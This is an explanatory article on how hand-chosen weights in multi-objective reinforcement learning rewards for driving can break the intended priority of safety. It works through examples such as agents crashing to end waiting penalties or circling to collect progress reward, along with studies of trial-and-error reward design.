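# Hand-Chosen Reward Weights in Reinforcement Learning and How They Break the Priority of Objectives

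## Weighted-sum rewards and the priority of objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number after each one. The designer supplies the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, but does not show the program which actions are right. Training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour produces the largest total.

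Designers usually have several objectives. An engineer training a self-driving car wants it to avoid danger, reach its destination and ride smoothly, in roughly that order of importance. The common approach is to score each objective separately, multiply each score by a chosen weight, and add the results. The weights are meant to preserve the order of importance, but they often don't, for mostly arithmetical reasons.

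### A car turning left

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes experiments in which a car must turn left at an intersection with other vehicles around. The *state* is the position, speed and heading of the car and of the vehicles near it at one moment. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as braking, accelerating or steering. Time runs in short steps, say a fifth of a second each. At every step, a *policy* determines the action. It is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An *episode*, or run, is one attempt at the turn, and it ends when the car arrives, hits something or runs out of time. Gu defines two distances from every obstacle. A car within the shorter distance counts as having collided. A car within the longer one, which is three times the shorter, is in an *unsafe state*,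 even if it touches nothing.

After step t the reward function returns a number R_t, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole run:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = Σ γᵗ R_t

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average return over the runs it would produce. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the learner in effect looks about two seconds ahead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes the usual view that for tasks that end, such as a single drive, the problem itself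 should have no discounting (γ = 1). Nearly all the driving papers it reviewed discount anyway, because discounting helps deep learning methods train.

### One number from several objectives

A learner has to be able to rank any two policies, including a fast, jerky one and a slow, smooth one. Separate scores for speed and smoothness do not settle which of those is better, but a single number does. Combining the scores is hard because they have different units. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should measure, including collisions, fuel and passenger experience. Breaking traffic law alone can bring fines, hours lost to the courts and perhaps time in jail. Knox and colleagues consider pricing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, a figure for weighing small reductions in the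 risk of death. Pricing makes the trade-offs visible but does not remove them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can postpone the choice until after training, but somebody usually has to make it before the car drives.

The *weighted-sum reward*, also called a linear reward, makes the choice in the plainest way:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score on one objective at the current step, and each w is a fixed weight. One of the rewards in Gu's experiments is R = 10·safe + (5 + 100·goal)·prog + comf, where all four variables are 0 or 1. *Safe* is 1 while the car keeps its distance, *prog* is 1 when the step has brought it nearer the goal, *comf* is 1 while acceleration and turning stay moderate, and *goal* becomes 1 when the car arrives.

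Suppose a change in driving loses a units of objective 1 and gains b units of objective 2. The reward stays the same when w₁a = w₂b, or b/a = w₁/w₂. The ratio w₁/w₂ is therefore an *exchange rate*, the amount of objective 2 that makes up for losing one unit of objective 1. In Gu's function, before the car arrives, one step of safety is worth two steps of progress or ten of comfort. Only these ratios matter, because doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves every comparison unchanged. The ratios also depend on the units. Someone who switches from metres to feet must divide the weight on progress by about 3.3 to keep the same reward, so a weight of 10 beside a weight of 1 does not in itself mean "ten times as important".

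The exchange rates carry over from steps to runs. Put the weighted sum into the formula for the return, regroup the terms, and the result is

G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ, where Gᵢ = Σ γᵗ rᵢ,t

Each Gᵢ is the discounted total for one objective, and the weights trade these totals against each other at the same rates. Discounting also sets a rate of exchange between present and future rewards. At γ = 0.99, an event 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now. At five steps a second, the penalty for a danger 14 seconds ahead is therefore reduced by about half relative to the reward for progress made now.

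The trade-offs implied by published rewards can be sobering. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017, as Knox and colleagues record it, added 1 for each metre along the route and subtracted 2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk, so two metres of progress offset the penalty. (The sidewalk term scored the change in overlap, so driving off the sidewalk again restored the 2 points.) A reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections subtracted 0.01 for every 200-millisecond step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for a successful crossing. The penalty for a collision therefore equalled the penalty for 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, of delay, and the reward for ten successful crossings. This reward is written as an unweighted sum, but the sizes of its terms act as weights.

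### What driving rewards usually contain

Most driving rewards draw on four kinds of term, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) classifies as safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision; others grow with a shorter time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or course). Progress terms reward distance, speed or arrival. Comfort terms penalize hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or sharp steering, though nine of the surveyed papers left comfort out. Traffic-rule terms cover matters such as lane keeping and speed limits. Most of the papers added the terms up, and a smaller group put hand-tuned weights on them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) still trains simulated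 drivers on a sum of nine terms per step: reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane alignment, lane centring, speed, reversing and a tiny time penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) instead multiplies its terms.

Distelzweig and colleagues also show how the weights affect driving, which few papers do. One of their networks receives the weights as part of its input, so the same trained network can drive under different settings. Reaching the goal always adds 1 to the reward. For the driver they call normal, a collision subtracts 3 plus a penalty that rises with speed; for the aggressive driver, it subtracts 0.2 plus the same penalty. Without the speed penalty, reaching the goal offsets five collisions under the aggressive setting and a third of a collision under the normal one. The aggressive drivers tended to go faster and overtake more often, as intended, but the match between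 setting and behaviour was imperfect. A learner may also fall short of what its reward favours, as when a normal driver failed to complete a left turn in one scene.

### What "safety comes first" can mean

Designers seldom state exactly what they expect the weights to achieve. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty so that collision avoidance "dominates" all other objectives. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) describes scaling factors tuned "with priority given to safety-related objectives". Such phrases could describe at least three different rules.

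The designer may be willing to accept a small loss of safety for a large gain in progress. A reward can allow such trades even when its description suggests a stricter priority. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) arranges driving objectives in priority levels. Terminal events such as a collision override the weighted sum, but most levels below them enter it with weights β^(i−1), where i is the level and β is less than 1. If β were 0.5, a gain of two units on one level would offset a loss of one unit on the level above.

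The designer may instead mean a limit, an amount of danger, possibly zero, that no run may exceed. Other objectives then decide among the runs that stay within it. Gu's safety shield sets such a limit. Before training, an exhaustive search through a formal model of the intersection finds the actions that keep the car from colliding or leaving the road whatever the other vehicles do, and the learner may choose only among those. Distelzweig and colleagues also use must-pass conditions, but in the score that grades finished drives, not in the reward they train on. The score is zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal, however smooth the ride. A car that waits safely until time runs out therefore scores no better than one that crashes.

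The strictest reading of priority is a *lexicographic order*, named after the way dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first is the same. If safety ranks above progress, the safer run is always preferred, however small the difference, and progress matters only between equally safe runs. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system that uses such an order and note two drawbacks. A strict ranking doesn't allow objectives of equal importance, and every objective needs a hand-tuned threshold. The threshold is probably unavoidable, because measured quantities almost never tie exactly, and the lower objectives would hardly ever count without some definition of "safe enough". With a threshold, the higher objective works somewhat like a limit.

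Two invented drives show how much the three readings can differ. Each lasts 12 seconds, or 60 steps, and neither ends in a collision. In the patient drive, the car waits for oncoming traffic, edges forward a little too far, spends one step in an unsafe state and covers 20 metres. In the prompt drive, it turns across the traffic, spends three steps in an unsafe state and covers 60 metres. Each metre earns a reward of 1, with no discounting.

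| Meaning of "safety first" | Setting | Preferred drive |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | An unsafe step costs 15 metres | Prompt (return 15 against 5) |
| Exchange rate | An unsafe step costs 25 metres | Patient (−5 against −15) |
| Limit | At most three unsafe steps | Prompt |
| Limit | At most two unsafe steps | Patient |
| Limit | No unsafe steps | Neither is allowed |
| Lexicographic order | None needed | Patient |

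The preference flips at an exchange rate of 20 metres per unsafe step, because the prompt drive gains 40 metres for two extra unsafe steps. A designer who chooses 15 can't tell from the number alone that it is on the wrong side. A limit of three gives the patient drive no credit for being safer, since both drives stay within it. The lexicographic order ranks a parked car above both drives because it has no unsafe steps, even though it makes no progress. Abouelazm and colleagues keep progress fairly high in their 2025 hierarchy because a learner with too little weight on moving may settle on standing still. Whether any choice of weights can reproduce a lexicographic order depends on how long runs can last and how finely the scores vary.

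### Single steps, whole runs and order breaks

The 15-metre setting can appear to put safety first when a designer looks at the reward one step at a time. At 36 km/h the car covers 2 metres in a step. The best unsafe step at that speed earns 2 − 15 = −13, while the worst safe step, standing still, earns 0, so every safe step outranks every unsafe one. Gu's weights also rank safe steps above unsafe ones until the car arrives, because an unsafe step loses the 10 for safety, which is more than progress and comfort can add together (5 + 1 = 6).

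This priority order applies to single steps, but the learner maximises the return, which is computed over a whole run. Under the 15-metre setting, the prompt drive gets a higher return than the patient one because it gains extra metres over many steps and has only two more unsafe steps. This is an *order break*, in which a run that is worse on a higher-priority objective gets a higher return than a run that is better on it. (If there are more than two objectives, the two runs must also be equal on every objective ranked above that one.) Some designers set the priority order over whole runs from the start. *RefineDrive* (2026) gives any trajectory that meets the hard safety conditions more reward than any trajectory that does not.

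Whether an order break is a mistake depends on what the designer meant. If the designer had thought it over and would accept one more step in an unsafe state in exchange for 15 metres of progress, the weights are correct. If the designer set a limit of three unsafe steps, the preference for the prompt drive is harmless, and the worrying case would be a run with four unsafe steps that outranks a run within the limit. Every order break is an error only if the designer meant the priority to be lexicographic.

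## How accumulated reward overturns the order

A reward that puts safety first at every step can still favour an unsafe run, because a penalty may apply once while the reward for progress recurs. Suppose each step of progress earns 1 and an unsafe manoeuvre incurs a one-time penalty of 20. If the manoeuvre makes possible more than 20 additional steps of progress, the unsafe run gets the higher return.

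A car is stuck in a narrow street behind a stopped delivery van. It can squeeze past at once, with less room than the designer considers safe, or wait until the van drives off. The car receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it moves along its route and 0 for each step of waiting, with a single penalty of 20 for squeezing past. Rewards are not discounted, and time runs out before the car can reach its destination either way. If the van stays for 15 steps, squeezing past gains 15 and loses 20, so waiting is better by 5. If the van stays for 30 steps, squeezing past is better by 10. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the preference flips when the van stays longer than four seconds, even though the gap beside it is just as narrow.

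The argument does not apply to every pair of runs. If the car would reach its destination in time either way, it would collect the same number of rewards for moving, so without discounting it would gain nothing by squeezing past. If a penalty applies at every unsafe step, as in Gu's function, the rewards for progress during those steps never outweigh the penalties until the car arrives. But squeezing past a van may take three unsafe steps and save thirty steps of waiting.

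Gu reports running into this mistake while choosing weights for the left turn, when the accumulated progress rewards exceeded the penalty for unsafe situations. Gu's alternative to fixed weights, a small state machine called a reward automaton, stops all rewards from rising while the car is too close to an obstacle. The car then gains nothing during the danger, but it can still gain reward afterwards.

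Reward functions for driving commonly mix terms that apply at every step with terms that apply once. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists small bonuses for each step without a collision alongside penalties for failing to reach the goal.

### The size a penalty needs

Let P be the one-off penalty, r the reward for a step of progress, and H the number of steps the car would otherwise spend waiting. Squeezing past earns r at each of those H steps. With discounting, the gain is

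r + γr + γ²r + … + γ^(H−1)r = r·S, where S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)

Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along, so subtracting γS from S cancels everything except the first term of S and the last term of γS. That leaves S(1 − γ) = 1 − γ^H. The penalty falls on the first step, so it keeps its full value. Waiting has the higher return only if

P > r(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting (γ = 1), S equals H, so the condition becomes P > rH. The table gives the value P must exceed when r is 1.

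| Steps of progress gained (H) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 33.1 | 17.4 |
| 60 | 60 | 45.3 | 19.1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 100 | 20 |

As H grows, γ^H shrinks towards 0 and the right-hand side approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 20r for γ = 0.95 and 100r for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, the penalty of 20 in the van example only just holds, however long the van stays. At γ = 0.99, it fails once the wait reaches 23 steps. Without discounting, every fixed penalty fails if the wait is long enough.

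The order holds because γ is 0.95, but designers usually choose γ to help training, not to protect safety. An engineer who later raises γ to 0.99, so that the learner takes account of events further ahead, makes the same penalty too small without changing any weight. If the designer judges finished drives by their undiscounted totals, as Knox and colleagues do, the trained car may also wait behind the van when the undiscounted total favours squeezing past.

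### What moves the threshold

The longer a run can last, the more reward a car can accumulate for progress. Time limits vary widely among the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely. Isele and colleagues stopped an attempt at an unobstructed intersection after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. With the original CARLA reward, the limit was the time a car needs to cover the route at 10 km/h, which for a one-kilometre route is six minutes, or 3,600 steps of a tenth of a second. If progress earns 1 per step without discounting, a penalty must exceed 100 on the shorter task and 3,600 on the longer one to outweigh a full run of progress. Weights that work at a single intersection may therefore fail on a longer route.

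Shortening the time step can have the same effect. If the van stays for four seconds, the car waits for 20 steps of 0.2 seconds or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. A reward of 1 for every step of movement adds up to 20 in the first case and 40 in the second, while the penalty for squeezing past remains 20. (A reward per metre escapes the problem, because the car covers half the distance in half the time.)

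Simulators make this change easy to overlook. The motorway task in highway-env, a driving simulator, runs for 40 seconds and by default gives −1 for a collision. In the version included in EnvPool, a library of training environments, the car makes one decision a second by default, and the decision rate and the collision reward are separate settings. Raising the rate to five decisions a second increases the number of speed rewards in a 40-second run from 40 to 200, while the collision reward stays at −1.

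With discounting, the effect of a shorter step also depends on γ. If γ stays at 0.95 when the step is halved, a reward of r per step still accumulates to at most 20r, but the learner looks only half as many seconds ahead. To keep the same look-ahead, the designer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.975, which raises the limit to about 39r. Published settings suggest that few designers make this adjustment. Most of the ten papers used γ = 0.99, although their steps ranged from 33 milliseconds, in a racing game, to 2 seconds. At that γ, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 5 per cent of its value with the shortest steps and about 95 per cent with the longest.

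A penalty counts for less when it arrives long after the choice that caused it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The decisive mistake is the earlier failure to brake. If a penalty of 100 comes 30 steps after that mistake, then at γ = 0.95 it counts for only 100 × 0.95³⁰, or about 21, when the car could still have braked in time.

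More generally, a penalty that arrives D steps late counts for γ^D·P. If the car earns r at each of the D steps before the collision and nothing afterwards, while the careful alternative earns nothing, the condition becomes

γ^D·P > r(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ)

Thomas and colleagues derive the same condition for a penalty that recurs forever instead of falling once. For a single penalty P delayed by 30 steps at γ = 0.95, P has to exceed 73r. If the run continues after the penalty, as it would after a near miss, later progress also counts and the threshold rises to 93r. Raising γ to 0.99 in that case increases the threshold to 135r, because the later progress keeps more of its value as well as the penalty.

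*RECREG* (2026) uses eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at unsafe states instead of at every step. The first violation therefore counts in full, however late it occurs.

Chance weakens a penalty as well, because training maximises the average return. Suppose the designer stops charging for the narrow gap and instead subtracts 1,000 for an actual collision with the van. If one attempt in a hundred ends in a collision, the penalty counts for 10 on average, and squeezing past pays off once the van would stay for a little more than 10 steps, or about two seconds. (The threshold is not exactly 10 if the collision also ends the run, since the car then loses whatever it would have earned later.)

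It is reasonable to weight a penalty by its probability. People accept small risks for small gains whenever they drive, and a learner that treated every conceivable collision as certain would never set off. The mistake is to read "1,000 against 1" as a ban on collisions, when it only sets how much other reward can make up for one. Under these weights, saving three seconds outweighs a 1 per cent risk of hitting the van.

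### When a crash costs less than waiting

Accumulated penalties can overturn the order too. Suppose the van has broken down and blocks the only way through. The designer subtracts 1 for every step of waiting to discourage cars from standing still. A collision subtracts 20 and ends the run. With 60 steps left, waiting until time runs out gives a return of −60, while driving into the van immediately gives −20. Crashing gives the higher return whenever the car would otherwise have to wait more than 20 steps.

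Gu describes this danger for any permanent obstacle on the only path to the goal, and attributes it to engineers not understanding their reward functions well enough. The fault is hard to see in the weights because nothing in the function rewards a collision. The collision is attractive because it ends the run, which stops the waiting penalties. The table compares three versions of the rule, again without discounting.

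| Rule | Wait for all 60 steps | Crash on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| A crash ends the run | −60 | −20 |
| The run continues after a crash, with the car still stuck | −60 | −79 |
| A crash ends the run, and every step earns 1 more | 0 | −19 |

If the run continues after the collision, the car receives the collision penalty and the penalties for the other 59 steps of waiting, so crashing gains nothing. The last row keeps the early ending but adds 1 to every reward, so waiting has no penalty and the car has no reason to crash.

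*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example in its study of penalties for unsafe states that end a run. From the starting state, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away, and every step carries a penalty of 1. If entering the unsafe state also carries a penalty of only 1, the best policy goes straight there, because the penalties on the safe route add up to 2. The penalty for the unsafe state has to exceed 2 for the safe route to be better. If the last step to the goal sometimes fails, each failure adds another penalty of 1, so the penalty for the unsafe state has to be larger still.

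*Reward Redesign*, the documentation of a small project that trains a car to keep its speed and spacing on a simulated ring road, describes a practical case of the same problem. Every term in the reward was zero or negative, and a typical step scored about −0.5. A full run of 5,000 steps therefore came to about −2,500, while the penalty for a collision was only 1, and a collision ended the run. A car that crashed at step 100 finished with about −51. With the simulator's built-in collision avoidance switched off, the agent learned to collide early. Discounting would not have fixed this, since at γ = 0.99 an endless series of −0.5 rewards still adds up to −50, fifty times the collision penalty. This is one developer's account, not a controlled experiment, but the arithmetic is enough to explain the behaviour.

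To remedy this, the project turned the cost into a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a collision, so that ending a run early could only lose reward. The highway-env simulator similarly forbids negative rewards because, according to its *Rewards* documentation, they may lead an agent to cause a collision in order to end the episode. The same page justifies rescaling rewards on the ground that adding a constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if every run lasts equally long, but not if a crash ends the run, as the last row of the table shows. If it were true here, forbidding negative rewards would not change the best policy.

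Some collision penalties remain larger than the accumulated penalty for waiting at a blocked road. In the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues, waiting the full 20 seconds adds up to only a tenth of the collision penalty, and at their γ of 0.99 it could never exceed that even with no time limit. The penalty for running out of time also matters. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) sets it at 10 and the collision penalty at 1 plus the speed in metres per second, so on these terms alone a crash below 9 metres per second is penalised less than running out of time.

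### Driving in circles to collect progress

Non-negative rewards remove the learner's reason to end a run early, but they can give it a reason to prolong the run. If every step brings a small reward and the run ends when the car arrives, the car may accumulate more reward by not arriving.

The best-known form of this problem is a loop. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and each step earns 1 if it brings the car nearer and 0 otherwise. Gu's variable *prog* follows this one-sided rule. A car that drives straight to the goal earns 20. A car that circles, spending 10 steps of each lap moving nearer and 10 moving away, earns 10 per lap, so after three laps it has earned 30 and is back where it started. In a run of 60 steps, an arrival bonus of more than 10 would make the direct drive earn more, but a longer run would need a larger bonus.

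Knox and colleagues note that learners in other tasks have literally gone round in circles, citing a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. Knox and colleagues found no blatant case in the driving papers they reviewed, but suspect that designers had seen such behaviour during training and changed the reward before publication.

The loop pays because the reward counts every approach and ignores every retreat. Paying for net distance removes the imbalance. If d_t is the distance to the goal after t steps, let the reward be d_t − d_(t+1), which is negative whenever the car moves away. Over a run of T steps, the rewards add up to

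(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_(T−1) − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

In the total reward, every distance between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total depends only on the starting and finishing distances. These are equal for a complete lap, so the lap earns exactly 0.

The cancellation is exact only without discounting. At γ = 0.95, a lap that begins with the approach earns about 8.0 for the first ten steps and loses only 4.8 for the retreat, because the retreat comes later. The net gain of 3.2 is much less than the 12.8 for driving straight to the goal, but it could still attract a car whose way to the goal is blocked. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 work on reward shaping, which Knox and colleagues recommend, provides a correction. The designer discounts the new distance before subtracting it, which makes the reward d_t − γd_(t+1), and the intermediate distances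 cancel again.

Other terms in the same reward can restore the incentive to loop. The driving simulator MetaDrive rewards the change in the car's position along the lane, which is a form of net progress. It also rewards speed at every step, as a fraction of an 80 km/h maximum. A car that circled a roundabout at 40 km/h would earn half of the full speed reward at every step for as long as the run lasted.

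Rewarding net distance also limits the total progress reward that a penalty must outweigh. Knox and colleagues consider a reward equal to the fraction of the route that the car covers in a step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip, however many steps it takes. Without discounting, the progress reward from one trip can therefore never outweigh a penalty larger than 1 that is certain to occur.

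They also point out that a service which always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average progress reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would probably prefer the cancellations. Rewarding net distance stops the car from collecting reward for the same progress twice, but the designer still has to decide how much half a trip is worth.

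### Why not simply choose a bigger penalty?

A competent designer who knew the inequality would not stop at 20. There is nothing wrong with that reply as arithmetic. If rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and the unsafe act brings a certain and immediate penalty, any P above r/(1 − γ) is enough. The difficulty lies in knowing what to put into the formula. With the probability q that the penalty occurs and the delay D before it does, the condition for a run that continues after the penalty is

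P > r(1 − γ^H)/[(1 − γ)·q·γ^D]

The table gives the penalty that the van example would need under different assumptions, with a wait of unlimited length.

| Assumptions | P must exceed |
|---|---|
| r = 1, γ = 0.95, penalty certain and immediate | 20 |
| The same, but r = 2 | 40 |
| The same as the first row, but γ = 0.99 | 100 |
| The same as the first row, but 30 steps late | 93 |
| The same as the first row, but with a 1% chance | 2,000 |
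| γ = 0.99, 30 steps late, with a 1% chance | About 13,500 |

The designer knows the discount factor and the time step, having chosen both, and can calculate r, the largest reward for a step, by counting everything the unsafe act could gain. If the reward has separate terms for speed, distance and overtaking, r is the sum of all three. A time limit puts an upper bound on the horizon. Anyone who later changes one of these settings has to check the penalty again, but someone who lengthens the episodes may not think of that as a change to the reward.

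The other quantities depend on the road and on the learner. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the penalty for an ordinary step by a factor to get the penalty for a bad one. They interpret the factor as the number of extra steps a car may take to avoid a bad region. In the van example this number is 20. To choose it well, the designer has to know the longest detour or delay that safety can require. Leahy and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning the exact factor is unknown, because nobody knows in advance how actions change the state. They suggest estimating it from experience, choosing it by rule of thumb or making it very large.

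Nangue Tasse and colleagues reach a similar result for unsafe states that end a run. The penalty they derive depends on the range of the rewards, the longest expected run and how much actions, rather than chance, decide the outcome. Such proofs show that a large enough penalty exists under stated conditions, but a very large penalty can slow learning. Raising the collision penalty also doesn't stop the circling car, because it never hits anything.

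The probability of a crash is especially awkward because it changes during training. Suppose the designer sets the collision penalty at 2,000 when one narrow pass in a hundred ends in a collision, so the average penalty is 20 per pass. As the learner steers more accurately, the collision rate falls to one in ten thousand. The average penalty is then 0.2, which the reward for a single step of progress is enough to offset. This may be acceptable if the designer objected only to collisions, since far fewer passes now end in one. But if the car was meant to keep its distance from the van, the penalty should be on the narrow gap itself, so that every narrow pass incurs it immediately.

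## Setting weights by trial and error

A designer who cannot calculate how large a penalty has to be can try one and see what happens. The designer picks a set of weights, trains a learner on the resulting reward, watches some runs, changes whichever weight seems responsible for the worst fault, and trains again. Suppose the first reward for the left turn produces a car that never leaves the stop line. The designer doubles the weight on progress. The next car turns promptly but passes too close to oncoming traffic, so the designer raises the weight on safety. The third car keeps its distance but brakes hard enough to annoy a passenger, so the designer raises the weight on comfort. The designer stops when satisfied with the driving in the runs they have watched.

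Almost everyone who has been asked sets reward weights by trial and error. For their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had published driving papers. In all 8 cases where the researchers described their process, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Both samples are small, and the first includes only researchers who replied, but their results agree. Gu uses a model checker to answer questions about the weights before training, which can avoid some rounds of trial and error.

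### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues studied the practice on a task so small that a computer can find the best behaviour exactly. They adapted the task, Hungry Thirsty, from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A run lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to drink when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat.

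A reward function for this task consists of four rewards, which Booth and colleagues list in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The score itself is the function [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might prefer something like [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], the best function in the 2009 paper, which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty. These numbers are rewards for states rather than weights on separate scores, but choosing their sizes is difficult in the same way.

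Booth and colleagues drew each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded reward functions that obviously favoured standing at the water, leaving 5,196. They trained a simple learner ten times on each function and added up the true score across the whole of training. They then repeated this after changing either the discount factor γ or the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the learner's estimates. In another experiment, they kept the settings fixed and changed the learning algorithm, using 107 reward functions that people had written by hand. The four algorithms were Q-learning, which is the simple learner from the main experiment, and PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks.

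As expected, a reward function could work well with one learner and badly with another. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average score of [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] was between about 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps per training with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, but only between about 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99. Changing the algorithm could matter even more. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN collected about 232,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, while A2C collected 107 and had in effect learned nothing.

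Their second hypothesis was that the best function for one learner might not be the best for another. The best function was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] at γ = 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] at γ = 0.5. When they compared algorithms in pairs, the best function differed in five of the six pairs. The exception was PPO and A2C, for which the plain score, [0, 0, 1, 1], was best in both cases.

The third hypothesis was the most worrying. If the problem is common, a ranking of all the functions under one learner should be a poor predictor of their ranking under another. Booth and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

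| What changed | Functions ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ, 0.99 against 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ, 0.99 against 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ, 0.8 against 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 against 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO against A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO against Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two learners agree on which of two reward functions is better about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

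Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits only its training data. Some of the effect may not be overfitting. Chance differences between training runs pull any rank correlation towards zero, and ten repetitions will not have removed them all. Changing γ can also change which policy is best, as it did for the car behind the van, so a reward function that fails at a new γ may be wrong for that γ rather than just hard to learn from. Still, the gaps for individual functions are far too large to be noise, so a designer who tunes a reward with one learner finds out rather little about how it will do with another.

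### Thirty designers at work

To test whether people have the same trouble, Booth and colleagues gave Hungry Thirsty to 30 participants from four US research universities. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and one was a postdoctoral researcher, but 7 were advanced undergraduates, who might not count as experts. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. The ten whose final agents scored best received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

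The plain score would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added something to it. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

Booth and colleagues then tested whether each submitted function encoded the task. Without training a learner, they computed the best policy for the function directly, using the participant's own γ, and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for the plain score. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, and 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 per cent, failed to encode the task, meaning that a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in at least one layout.

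The figure for overfitting, 68 per cent, is based on a smaller group, the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on these functions with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 participants, a function they had tried earlier did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which produced about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which produced about 1,000. The participants had little reason to avoid overfitting, since the bonus depended only on how well the reward worked with the algorithm they had chosen. Overfitting becomes a problem when somebody reuses the reward with another algorithm, or uses it to compare two algorithms and assumes the comparison is fair.

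The recordings suggest why participants wrote invalid functions. Most (83 per cent) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was. One gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best state, −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst, and numbers in between to the other two. Another set the two extremes and then gave a middle state "some arbitrary small value". Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of these saw that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". But this participant still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

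Booth and colleagues conclude that this step-by-step view of reward was the main cause of the invalid functions. Their evidence is what people said while working on a single task, and they did not test whether teaching some participants about accumulation helped them do better. The arithmetic still makes their explanation plausible.

### States in the right order, runs in the wrong one

An invented simplification, which is not taken from Booth and colleagues, reproduces the error in a few lines. Being fed earns 1, being hungry but not thirsty earns b, and being hungry and thirsty earns 0. The food is 6 steps from the water. An agent that behaves as intended eats for 10 steps, becomes thirsty, walks 6 steps to the water, drinks and walks 6 steps back. That cycle takes 22 steps and earns

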